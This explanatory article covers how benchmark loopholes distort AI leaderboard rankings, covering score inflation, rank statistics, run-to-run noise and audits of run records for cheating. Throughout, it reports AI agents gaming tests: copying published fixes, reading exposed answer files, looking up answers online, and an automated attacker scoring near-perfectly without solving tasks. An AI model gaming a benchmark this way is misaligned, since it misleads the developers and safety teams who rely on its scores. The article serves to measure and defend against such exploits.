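# Measuring how much a known loophole distorts a ranking before fixing it

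## Why a loophole can exist without changing a ranking

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. A leaderboard ranks those systems by score. Early language-model benchmarks consisted mostly of questions with known answers. Many current ones test agents, which are models that work through a long job, such as repairing software, by calling tools and changing files.

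Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sets out the fairly settled vocabulary for such tests. One attempt at a task is a trial, or run, and a grader is the logic that scores it. The run record, which Anthropic calls a transcript, holds everything that happened during the attempt, including the model's reasoning and tool calls, so that someone can later see how the model got its score. The harness is the software that gives a model its tasks, tools and environment and collects its answers. Testers usually run each task several times because a model's output varies between runs.

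A reward model is an AI model that scores the outputs of other models. Developers use the scores to train a model towards high-scoring answers, or to pick the best of several. A reward model also produces a ranking, though usually of answers.

Researchers have learned to trust a leaderboard's ranking more than its scores. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, draws its evidence for this from image recognition. Accuracy figures on ImageNet, the central benchmark of the 2010s, do not carry over to other datasets, even similar ones, but the ranking of models largely does. Researchers even built a deliberately different dataset, ImageNot, from noisy web data, trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and got the same ranking. Rankings are less reliable for language models, because each has trained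 on an unknown amount of material resembling the test, and a worse model may score higher simply because it trained on more of it. The essay proposes training every model a little further on the same task data before testing it, the procedure that *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) studies.

People act on these rankings. Practitioners use scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 software repair tasks, to choose models, according to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). Safety teams use such scores to track how quickly models are gaining abilities that could become dangerous. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering as part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks. A technical report from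 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers who name intolerable capabilities in advance and tie test results to decisions about building and releasing models. Some safety organisations run the tests themselves. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety removed the history from each code repository and blocked access to GitHub, which hosts the original fixes, but warned that stronger models might find other ways around these restrictions.

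### Exploitability, use, inflation and rank

The centre was blocking a loophole, which is a feature of a test or scoring rule that lets an entrant gain score without the ability being tested. An exploit is an actual use of a loophole by a model, its developer or, on a leaderboard that ranks by votes, a voter. Researchers usually call exploits by models reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, applies the term to the gaming of both learned reward models and visible test cases. *Leaderboard integrity update*, from the operators of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work in a command-line terminal, reserves the word "cheating" for a different case, in which a submitter alters the benchmark to an agent's advantage or feeds the agent information about particular tasks.

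Reports of a loophole often combine several quantities that should be measured separately. One is *exploitability*, the most an entrant could add to its score by using the loophole. Auditors usually estimate it by counting weak spots. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, checked 1,968 tasks across five terminal benchmarks and found that frontier models could hack 323 of them, or 16%, from the task description alone. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks, with ten working exploits. Even to serve as an upper limit on the gain, such a count must be converted into points. An entrant that would honestly solve 70% of the hackable tasks can gain only on the other 30%, so if 16% of tasks are hackable, its score can rise by about five points.

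*Prevalence of use* is the share of runs or entrants that used the loophole. It can be tiny even on a benchmark with many loopholes, but it can also be large. Jain found in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of one model's successes on SWE-Bench Pro came from retrieving the known fix.

*Score inflation* is an entrant's reported score minus the score it would have had without the loophole. *Change of rank* is the difference between the published order and the counterfactual ranking, which is the order with the loophole closed. Any of the other three quantities can be large without any change of rank.

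### A model of the score

A small piece of arithmetic connects them:

observed score = ability + (share of tasks with an exploit × average gain per exploit) + noise

The product in brackets is the score inflation. Noise is whatever would change if somebody simply repeated the test.

SWE-Bench Pro gives a rough worked case. Dan and colleagues report that a frontier model copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, 237 of those 351 still held up. The model had therefore used the loophole on 48% of the benchmark's 731 tasks but owed it only 114 passes, an average gain of about a third of a task per use. Multiplying the two gives some 16 points of inflation, where a bare count of uses would have suggested 48. (The 16 is approximate. Some of the 114 may have failed by bad luck the second time.)

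Now take two entrants, A and B, with A the more able. Leaving noise aside, A's lead on the leaderboard is its lead in ability minus whatever extra inflation B enjoys. That extra is the differential inflation. B passes A only if

B's inflation − A's inflation > A's ability − B's ability.

Inflation that the two share cancels out. Suppose a third entrant, C, joins them, and the three have abilities of 70, 68 and 60.

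| Case | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exploits | 70 | 68 | 60 | A, B, C |
| Everyone gains 5 | 75 | 73 | 65 | A, B, C |
| Only B gains 3 | 70 | 71 | 60 | B, A, C |
| Only C gains 5 | 70 | 68 | 65 | A, B, C |

C would need to gain more than 8 points to pass B and more than 10 to pass A. The only case that changes the order has the least inflation, an average of one point per entrant, compared with five when everyone gains. Average inflation is therefore a poor guide to whether a ranking is wrong.

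The same thing happens with real systems. *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* (2026) compares models with and without answers leaking into the examples they receive alongside a question. On one citation task, a variant called PluRel trailed the baseline model by 0.0130 without the leak, on a classification score that runs from 0 to 1, and led by 0.0003 with it. The leak shifted the comparison by 0.0133 in PluRel's favour, just enough to reverse their order on that task. Shifts this small can leave the median across all tasks almost unchanged.

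Inflation shared by all systems can leave their ranking intact. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) changed one rule for grouping test items and recomputed the results of eight systems. All eight results moved in the same direction, and the ranking stayed the same. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) make the same distinction between uniform and differential effects for test questions that leak into training data. They found the order of 47 public models almost unchanged.

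Even when entrants use a loophole equally often, weaker ones have more to gain, because it adds nothing on tasks an entrant would have solved anyway. If A, B and C all use it on a random fifth of the tasks and always pass there, their scores become 76, 74.4 and 68. The order stays the same, but every gap shrinks by a fifth. If they use it on every task, all three tie at 100.

Shrinking gaps matter because scores are noisy. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 benchmarks and found that in 12 of them the top tier contained more than one model, and there was too little evidence to rank those models reliably. In the example, A's two-point lead over B might be luck even if no model exploits the loophole.

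The amount of inflation needed to change a ranking also depends on where in the table it occurs. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen models on 26 long engineering tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 10.4 points, while second, third and fourth place lie within 3.0 points of each other. Four undeserved points would lift the fourth-place model to second, but would leave the runner-up where it is.

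Cole and colleagues found attempts to exploit the loophole in 38 of 2,912 runs, and eight of those runs scored above zero. Setting those eight scores to zero lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points. The closest neighbours on the leaderboard are about 0.4 points apart, so the change could not alter the ranking.

The same benchmark shows how a ranking can change when one model gains much more than the others. Cole and colleagues grade each solution on hidden cases, but they also calculated what each model would have scored on the practice cases it could see. Every model would have done better, most of them by 10 to 22 points. Gemini 4 Argon would have gained 35 points and climbed from eighth place to fifth.

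*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses a general economic model of this, in which people differ both in what they would do if nobody were watching (their "natural action") and in how easily they can push that action upwards (their "gaming ability"). As the stakes rise, observed behaviour carries more information about gaming ability and less about the natural action. This happens because people differ in how well they game. If every entrant on a leaderboard gamed equally well, their scores would be inflated but could still put them in the right order.

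When a reward model scores candidate answers, the answers are the entrants and their real quality is the "ability". A loophole that adds the same bonus to every answer's score doesn't change which one wins, but one that adds it only to some answers can let a worse answer win.

### Expose, exploit, mislead

The score model assumes that someone can tell when a loophole affected a run. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) provides a way to establish this for a single run. It describes a measurement failure in three steps. The test *exposes* a shortcut, such as a public solution or a readable answer file. The agent *exploits* it. The resulting score then *misleads*, because readers take it as evidence of the ability being tested. An auditor has to find evidence for each step in the run record, the submitted work and the grader's output.

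In practice, one link can occur without the others. An agent may never open an answer file within its reach. It may read a hidden file and then submit work that doesn't use it, or copy exposed answers and receive no credit for them. Shao and colleagues count none of these runs as misleading. An agent can also receive undeserved credit without exploiting anything, as when an empty submission received full marks in one benchmark. In the score model, such credit still belongs in the inflation term.

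To put a size on the last link, Shao and colleagues define the Mislead gap,

G = S_exploit − S_intended,

where S_exploit is the score obtained through the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. They compute it only where a defensible comparison exists, such as a re-run with the shortcut removed. Five cases qualified, with gaps from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale where 1 is full marks. The empty submission accounts for the 1.00. The 0.447 comes from Frontier Science, a set of research tasks published by OpenAI, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the rest 0.403.

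These gaps are for particular cases and correspond to the "average gain per exploit" in the score model. They don't measure how often the gain occurs. A gap of 1.00 on one task in a hundred moves a benchmark score by one point.

Even when exploits greatly inflate scores on a benchmark, the ranking can stay the same. Shao and colleagues examined 480 Frontier Science runs from each of two models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6. GPT-5.5 passed 283 and Kimi-k2.6 passed 211. The audit judged 65.0% of GPT-5.5's passes and 69.7% of Kimi-k2.6's misleading, a difference within the margin of error. Counting every misleading pass as a failure would lower GPT-5.5's score from 59% to about 21% and Kimi-k2.6's from 44% to about 13%, leaving GPT-5.5 ahead.

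That calculation is only suggestive. The two models would have earned some of their copied passes without copying, and the number may differ between them. If GPT-5.5 kept none of its copied passes, Kimi-k2.6 would overtake it by keeping about a quarter of its own. The calculation lacks S_intended for each model, and estimating it is most of the work of measuring a loophole.

### Why measure before fixing

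It is worth estimating how much a loophole distorts a ranking before closing it, because the repair usually takes work and can create new problems. When Dan and colleagues overhauled SWE-Bench Pro to fix faulty tasks as well as loopholes, 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours on the reported problems. The revision dropped 89 of the 731 tasks, so scores on the new version are not directly comparable with scores on the old. The engineers also changed four tasks to correct supposed defects that a later review rejected.

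## Choosing what to measure: scores, ranks and noise

Whether a loophole has distorted a ranking depends partly on what people use the ranking for. Suppose eight entrants, P to W, took a test with a loophole, and an auditor learned exactly what each would have scored with the loophole closed.

| Entrant | Reported score | Rank | Score with loophole closed | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 74 | 1 | 66 | 3 |
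| Q | 72 | 2 | 70 | 1 |
| R | 71 | 3 | 68 | 2 |
| S | 67 | 4 | 64 | 4 |
| T | 60 | 5 | 57 | 5 |
| U | 55 | 6 | 52 | 6 |
| V | 49 | 7 | 47 | 7 |
| W | 40 | 8 | 40 | 8 |

Someone choosing a single winner would wrongly pick P over Q because of the loophole. It wouldn't change a shortlist of three for further trials, since P, Q and R make the list either way.

Whether a model reaches a safety threshold depends on its score, not its rank. If a developer adds safeguards to any model that scores 69 or more on a dangerous skill, it would add them to P, Q and R based on the reported scores, but only to Q based on the corrected scores. If every entrant had lost exactly six points, the order would have stayed the same and no model would have reached the threshold. A loophole makes models look more capable than they are, which leads to unnecessary safeguards, whereas a faulty task that rejects correct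 answers can leave a dangerous model below the threshold.

The auditor also has to decide which entrants to close the loophole for. The table shows the scores with it closed for everyone, which gives the counterfactual ranking. Closing it for P alone, while the others keep their inflated scores, puts P fourth, behind S. That calculation suits an operator deciding what to do about one submission, but it is a bad way to find the best entrant because it penalises P for something S also did. An operator can produce this ranking by accident if a detector catches one entrant's exploits and misses everyone else's.

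The choice of entrants also matters. On agent benchmarks, an entrant is normally a model together with a harness, and the harness can matter as much as the model. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) moved GPT-5.4 from one harness to another, and its accuracy changed by about 20 points under the standard time limit. If only one harness exposes a loophole, an auditor who compares models across harnesses may mistake the loophole's effect for a difference between the models.

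### Measuring a change of order

The simplest measure is the mean score change, −3.0 points in the table, though gains and losses can cancel in it.

Kendall's tau works from pairs. Eight entrants make 28 pairs. Count the pairs that stand in the same order in both rankings, subtract those that stand in opposite orders, and divide by the total:

τ = (same − opposite) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Only P–Q and P–R change order, so tau is (26 − 2)/28, or 0.86.

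Spearman's correlation uses d, the number of places each entrant moves:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

P moves two places and Q and R one each, so the squares add up to 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/504, or 0.93. (Both formulas assume that no scores tie.)

*Top-k overlap* is the share of the original top k that remains in the top k afterwards. In the table, it is 0 for k = 1, 1/2 for k = 2 and 1 for k = 3. The *largest rank move* is P's fall of two places.

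The *probability that a pair swaps* requires an estimate of chance error. Suppose the difference between any two scores has a standard error of three points. If the measured gaps are the true ones and the errors follow a normal curve, Q would score above P in about 25% of repeats of the original test and 91% of repeats with the loophole closed.

Correlations of 0.86 and 0.93 can mislead because they look like near-perfect agreement even though the winner has changed. Both statistics give a reversal at the top the same weight as one at the bottom, so their values would be the same if the last three entrants had changed places in the same way instead.

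Rank correlations also depend on who else is in the table. If twelve weak entrants are added below W, all in the same order before and after, tau rises to 0.98 and Spearman's correlation to more than 0.99, even though the reordering at the top is the same. A leaderboard with a long tail of old models will therefore look stable almost regardless of what a loophole does to its leaders.

Tau and Spearman's correlation can also differ on how much a ranking has changed. If the leader in a ranking of eight falls to fifth place and the four below it each move up one, four pairs reverse. If first instead swaps with second, third with fourth, and so on down the table, four pairs also reverse. Tau is 0.71 in both cases. Spearman's correlation is 0.76 for the leader's fall and 0.90 for the swaps, because it squares each change in rank, which gives long moves extra weight.

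Top-k overlap does not measure order within the list, and a tiny score gap at the cut-off can change the overlap. Where entrants' scores are tightly packed, a large change in rank may reflect a trivial change in score. Even when two entrants have almost certainly swapped places, the swap may not matter, because a test with enough tasks can reliably detect a gap too small for anyone to care about. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, address this by having users choose an indifference margin in advance, for example two percentage points, and treat two models as equivalent if the gap between them is smaller.

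It makes sense to choose statistics that fit the decision. For picking a winner, the relevant statistics are who comes first and how likely the leaders are to swap places. For a shortlist, the relevant statistic is overlap at the length of the list, and for a threshold, it is the score changes of entrants near the line. Choosing the statistic after seeing the results is risky, because an auditor could use the table above to report either "93% correlation" or "wrong winner".

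### The noise floor

Real auditors don't know exact scores. The most familiar source of uncertainty is binomial error, the chance variation in a count of passes and failures. If an entrant passes a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 80% on 89 tasks, the standard error is 4.2 points and the 95% interval is about ±8 points. On 500 tasks, the interval narrows to about ±3.5 points.

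Running each task several times complicates this, because five attempts at one task carry less information than attempts at five tasks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate two components of a score's variance:

variance = (variation between tasks + variation within tasks / R) / N

Here N is the number of tasks and R is the number of runs of each task. More runs reduce only the within-task part. Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, running each problem five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%.

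They also show that treating the 495 runs as 495 separate tests gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems. For performance on the same 99 problems, the interval was about twice as wide as it should have been. An auditor asking whether closing a loophole changed the results on these particular tasks needs to allow only for variation between runs, but must also allow for the choice of tasks when asking which entrant is better at this kind of work.

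Agents' scores can vary substantially between identical runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested each configuration ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Results still vary when the temperature is set to 0, which is meant to make a model always choose its most likely next token. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, had the same model attempt 980 tasks twice at that setting, and 113 of them flipped between pass and fail. Flips in opposite directions partly cancel in a total score, but an auditor who looks at individual tasks could easily mistake them for effects of a fix.

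Computing infrastructure also adds noise. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The model scored six points higher under the most generous setting than under the strictest. Part of the difference came from the system killing tasks that briefly used too much memory, and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% as limits were relaxed. Ample resources also let the agent use methods that needed more resources than the tighter limits allowed. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads of under three points unless the test conditions are documented and match.

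In a loophole study, the original test and the version with the loophole closed need the same machines and the same time and memory limits. Otherwise a stricter sandbox may lower scores for reasons unrelated to the loophole. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set resources for version 4.0, and gave every task an eight-hour time limit so that leading models would rarely or never run out of time.

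#### Intervals for ranks

A paired bootstrap shows how uncertainty in scores affects ranks. For a benchmark of 89 tasks, it draws 89 at random with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It scores every entrant on that same draw, ranks them, and repeats the process a few thousand times. If there are several runs per task, it draws among those too. An entrant's rank interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of its ranks, and the share of draws in which Q beats P estimates the probability that Q ranks above P.

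The method is "paired" because all entrants face the same draw of tasks. An unusually hard draw lowers all their scores but has much less effect on the gaps between them. To study a loophole, the auditor can calculate the original ranking and the ranking with the loophole closed on each draw, then record tau or the changes in rank between them.

Using this method, Zhou and colleagues found that 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard were too close to separate at the 95% level. All but one model had a rank interval covering two to four places. *SOTA or Luck?* tabulates the share of draws in which each model takes each place, which gives the chance that the published leader belongs in first place.

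The width of a rank interval depends on what the analyst treats as a random draw. Neuhof and Benjamini compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, the models separated clearly. When they treated the subjects as a sample from all possible subjects, the rank intervals overlapped and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The narrow intervals apply only to that exact test, so a claim about knowledge in general needs the wide ones. Neuhof and Benjamini built their intervals from paired significance tests, but the same choice arises with a bootstrap.

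#### Comparing with a plain repeat

A change in rank is evidence of the loophole's effect only if it is larger than the changes that come from rerunning the test. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up programs, ran eight agents three times on every task and ranked them separately in each round. Nothing had changed between rounds, yet Kendall's tau between any two of them was only 0.79 to 0.86, meaning that two or three of the 28 pairs of agents had swapped order.

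The invented table also has eight entrants and a tau of 0.86. On *Accelerate Bench*, that tau would not be evidence of distortion, but the location of the swaps would be. The same agents came first, second and last in all three rounds, and the only swaps were between third and fourth and among fifth to seventh. A fix that removed the winner from first place would therefore stand out even if its tau looked ordinary.

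If a benchmark already runs each task several times, this comparison needs no extra runs, because the first run of every task can serve as one test and the second run as another. A single round is noisier than an average over all the runs, so the closed test should also be split into single rounds before the two are compared.

Re-scoring recorded runs needs a different control, since nobody runs the entrants again. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) provide one in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*. They applied stricter tests to the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, which rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. Of the 18 neighbouring pairs whose scores had differed, eight changed order, and tau between the old and new leaderboards was 0.51. Deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random also reversed about eight pairs, with a 95% range of four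 to eleven, so the reversals alone don't show that the original tests had seriously distorted the ranking.

The correction still mattered. Dong and colleagues also sorted the agents into tiers, groups of agents whose scores are too close to separate on the benchmark. The stricter tests cut the top tier from 23 agents to five. The order of neighbouring agents was mostly noise both before and after the correction, but the original tests had made 18 agents look equal to the leading group. That would matter to someone drawing up a shortlist, and counting swapped neighbours wouldn't reveal it.

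### When scores move and ranks don't

Some of the clearest evidence on how changes in scores can differ from changes in ranks concerns faulty tasks and scoring rules, not exploits. It shows how the statistics behave on real leaderboards but doesn't measure the effect of any loophole.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the best documented case. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and some of the 28 had more than one fault. In 16, the instructions and the tests disagreed, so agents often failed with valid solutions. Twelve had broken because outside software or web pages had changed, and eight had environment problems such as too little memory. The team then ran 19 agents on both versions.

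Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that scores rose by as much as 12.1 points, the gain for Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness. The two rankings still had a Spearman correlation of 0.958, with a 95% interval of 0.881 to 0.979 from resampling the tasks, and no agent moved more than three places.

With 19 entrants, a correlation of 0.958 implies that the squared rank changes add up to about 48. That is a typical move of one or two places per agent, enough for someone choosing between neighbours to notice. Some of this movement may be noise, because Buchanan and colleagues compare the two versions with each other and not with a second run of version 2.0. The top two entries on Terminal-Bench's version 2.1 leaderboard are close enough for noise to change their order, with scores of 83.8% and 83.1% and error margins of 1.2 and 1.1 points.

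The ranking stayed broadly the same because the repairs mostly helped agents in proportion to their ability. Nineteen of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, and weak agents rarely solved them even after the repair. The two weakest agents lost accuracy. A straight line fitted to the scores has a slope of 1.04, so the repairs slightly widened the gaps between agents. A loophole that every agent uses tends to narrow those gaps.

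Across the whole benchmark, the changes on repaired tasks add about four points to the average agent's score, but this average hides how much the effect varied by task. Pass rates rose on 17 of the repaired tasks and fell on ten. On one of those ten, a broken environment had left the grader without a correct answer to check against, and it had been giving credit for wrong output. Five tasks, all with mismatched instructions and tests, accounted for about 63% of the total movement.

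#### The Auto Benchmark Audit

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, May 2026) makes a stronger claim about ranks. According to the abstract, removing faulty tasks "shifts model rankings" and raises average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The paper's Auto Benchmark Audit used an AI agent to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 25.7% of them. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 such findings.

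In their main text, Wang and colleagues support their claim about rankings largely with average score gains. Removing all flagged tasks raised scores by a mean of 10.5 points across five benchmarks, and they conclude from this that audit findings can significantly affect leaderboard rankings. That doesn't follow, because removing tasks that most agents fail raises average scores whether or not the tasks are faulty, and can leave the order unchanged. They concede in their appendix that the average gain does not by itself show how much the rankings change.

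The appendix reports rank changes for two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three stayed in place, while one agent further down rose eight places and another fell eight. But only half a point separates seventh place from fifteenth in the new table, which is two or three tasks at most on a benchmark of 500 tasks or fewer. When Wang and colleagues removed only the tasks with major faults, most moves shrank to two places or fewer.

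Terminal-Bench 2 gives better support. Removing all flagged tasks left the leader in first place but moved some agents by seven places, and the gains were much more uneven. ForgeCode with GPT-5.4 gained 5.7 points and fell from third to seventh, while Terminus-KIRA with Claude Opus 4.6 gained 13.6 and rose from eleventh to fourth. Differences that large could well reorder a table for reasons other than chance. Testing this would require adapting Dong and colleagues' control to remove the same number of tasks at random.

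#### Changing only the scoring rule

Ranks can also change a lot while the agents' work stays the same. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, July 2026) compares GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks in which agents try to make software run faster. Eight submissions appear on both. The official rankings order 9 of the 28 pairs differently, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.36 and a Spearman correlation of 0.45. GPT-5 is seventh on one benchmark and second on the other.

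The benchmarks contain different tasks, so some disagreement is natural. But they also score differently. GSO counts the tasks on which an agent at least matches an expert's speed-up. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speed-up by the expert's on each task, and combines these ratios with a harmonic mean:

score = N / Σ(1 / max(ratio, 0.001))

A task adds 1 to the sum in the denominator if the agent matches the expert, but it can add 1,000 if the agent fails badly. Chen and colleagues found that the worst ten of the 498 tasks made up 58.5% to 82.8% of that sum, depending on the submission.

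Applying GSO's rule to the recorded SWE-fficiency results raised their Spearman correlation with GSO's ranking from 0.45 to 0.76. Applying SWE-fficiency's rule to the GSO results gave a correlation of only 0.24 with SWE-fficiency's official ranking, lower than the original 0.45. The rules explain some, but clearly not all, of the difference between the leaderboards.

The cleanest comparison uses SWE-fficiency alone. Chen and colleagues raised the floor in the formula from 0.001 to 0.5, so that no single failure could add more than 2 to the sum. Six of the eight submissions changed rank, and eight of the 28 pairs reversed order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.43. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from first to third. The agents' outputs did not change, so run-to-run variation cannot explain the new ranking.

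An auditor has to choose the scoring rule before closing a loophole. On a 500-task benchmark that counts passes, setting one exploited run to zero lowers an entrant's score by 0.2 percentage points. Under a harmonic mean with a very low floor, the same correction could drop the entrant several places.

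## Counting how often a loophole was used

How much a loophole inflates scores depends first on how many runs used it, which you can't learn by counting a benchmark's weak spots. BenchJack, the automated attacker introduced in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. But auditors who read ordinary runs on several well-known benchmarks found successful exploits in less than 1% of runs.

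Those auditors worked from the run records. People can rarely read all of them, because agents now produce so much text. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, cite evaluations that use 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task. An AI model therefore usually does the first reading, so the auditor has to measure the model's mistakes as well as the entrants' exploits.

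### How a record audit works

An audit starts with a written definition of what counts as cheating, and two government bodies have published different ones. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), say a model cheats when it solves a task by exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how it works in practice. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts any forbidden or out-of-scope action that a model takes to reach its goal by a shortcut. An agent that searches the web for the answer and finds nothing has cheated under the British definition but not the American one.

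The definition needs examples that suit the benchmark, showing what to count and what to leave out. In CAISI's tests, agents mostly went online to install software packages, which is legitimate, but some looked up published answers. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that AI reviewers did best with concrete examples of both kinds. The audit also exposed faults in CAISI's instructions. On one cyber benchmark, the prompt forbade agents to look up any additional information about a vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the target's source code. Clearer rules reduced false alarms.

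In their audit of OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues counted an attempt only if the agent's commands showed its purpose. They used the agent's stated reasoning only as supporting evidence, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others. An audit that relied on stated reasoning would count more exploits by the models that reveal more.

The reviewer also needs the intended solution and the run's score. CAISI's AI reviewers struggled to tell from the record alone whether an agent had passed. They also raised false alarms on capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles where the solver must find a secret string, because designers hide these strings in so many ways. The reviewers became significantly more reliable when they were given write-ups and solution files.

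#### Choosing the runs

If the auditor can't review every run, sampling more heavily near the top of the ranking makes sense, because a small error there can change the winner. The overall estimate must then correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose 20 entrants have 500 runs each, and the auditor reviews 300 runs from each of the top four and 25 from each of the rest. If 5% of the sampled runs from the top four contain exploits and 1% of those from the rest do, the pooled sample gives a rate of 4%. But the top four produced only a fifth of all runs, so the correct estimate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.8%.

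The sample size depends on the rate that the auditor wants to rule out. If a share p of runs contains an exploit and the reviewer catches a share s of those, the chance of reviewing n runs and finding nothing is

(1 − s × p)ⁿ

Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a rate of 5% or more takes about 75 clean runs if human readers catch 80% of violations, and about 120 if an AI scanner catches half. By the same formula, ruling out a rate of 1% or more with that scanner would take about 600.

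These figures assume that runs are independent, which is optimistic when many runs share a task. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software vulnerabilities, several models found the same loopholes in the same few of its 15 tasks, so reading 120 runs spread over those 15 tasks gives less information than reading one run from each of 120 tasks.

#### Reviewing and checking

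CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a typical set-up. Three AI models each read the run record, the intended solution, the original score and a list of known kinds of cheating on that benchmark, with an "other" category for anything new. Each model reports what it found, how confident it is on a scale of 1 to 10, and which messages contain the evidence. CAISI averages the confidence scores and reports detections with an average of 5 or more.

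CAISI recommends starting with AI reviewers that flag too much, such as every internet search or every successful solution that differs from the intended one. People can then discard the false alarms and tighten the instructions, whereas a reviewer that flags sparingly might miss an entire type of exploit without anyone noticing. Runs on which the reviewers disagree are especially useful for finding unclear rules. CAISI also stores the human verdicts to test later versions of the detector against them.

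Checking flagged runs by hand reveals false alarms but not misses. To estimate the misses, people must also read a random sample of unflagged runs, preferably without knowing whether the detector flagged them.

#### Separating attempts from successes

Many attempts to exploit a loophole gain nothing. Mohl and colleagues grade violations from 0 to 3, where 1 means ambiguous evidence, 2 means a clear violation that doesn't seem to affect the validity of the result, and 3 means a violation that changes whether runs pass. Only grade 3 belongs in an estimate of score inflation. Attempts are still worth recording, because an exploit that failed may succeed after the harness changes or when a better model tries it.

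The exploit rate also depends on the denominator, and the score formula requires the share of all runs. CAISI reports shares of all runs, but Jain's figure of 63% for SWE-Bench Pro is a share of one model's successes. If a model passes 30% of its runs and a tenth of those passes contain an exploit, the rate is 10% of successes but 3% of all runs.

### Correcting for detector error

A detector can miss exploits and it can flag clean runs. Its *sensitivity* is the share of runs with an exploit that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of clean runs that it leaves unflagged. The flagged share therefore mixes correct flags with false alarms:

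flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Rearranging this gives the prevalence:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains its use in medicine, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges.

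Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 4% of runs. The estimated prevalence is

(0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.78 ≈ 2.6%

In 1,000 runs, the detector raises 40 flags. About 26 of the runs contain an exploit, and the detector catches about 20 of these and misses about five. The other 20 or so flags are false alarms. The detector wrongly flags only 2% of clean runs, but there are about 974 clean runs, so it raises nearly as many false alarms as correct flags.

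False alarms dominate when exploits are rarer still. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for the share of positive results that are correct, which here is

sensitivity × prevalence / flagged share

For the same detector, it gives these results:

| True prevalence | Correct flags per 1,000 runs | False alarms per 1,000 runs | Share of flags that are correct |
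|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 2.4 | 19.9 | 11% |
| 2.6% | 20.8 | 19.5 | 52% |
| 10% | 80 | 18 | 82% |
| 30% | 240 | 14 | 94% |

At a prevalence of 0.3%, an operator who disqualified every flagged run would throw out about eight clean runs for each exploit.

#### How certain the correction is

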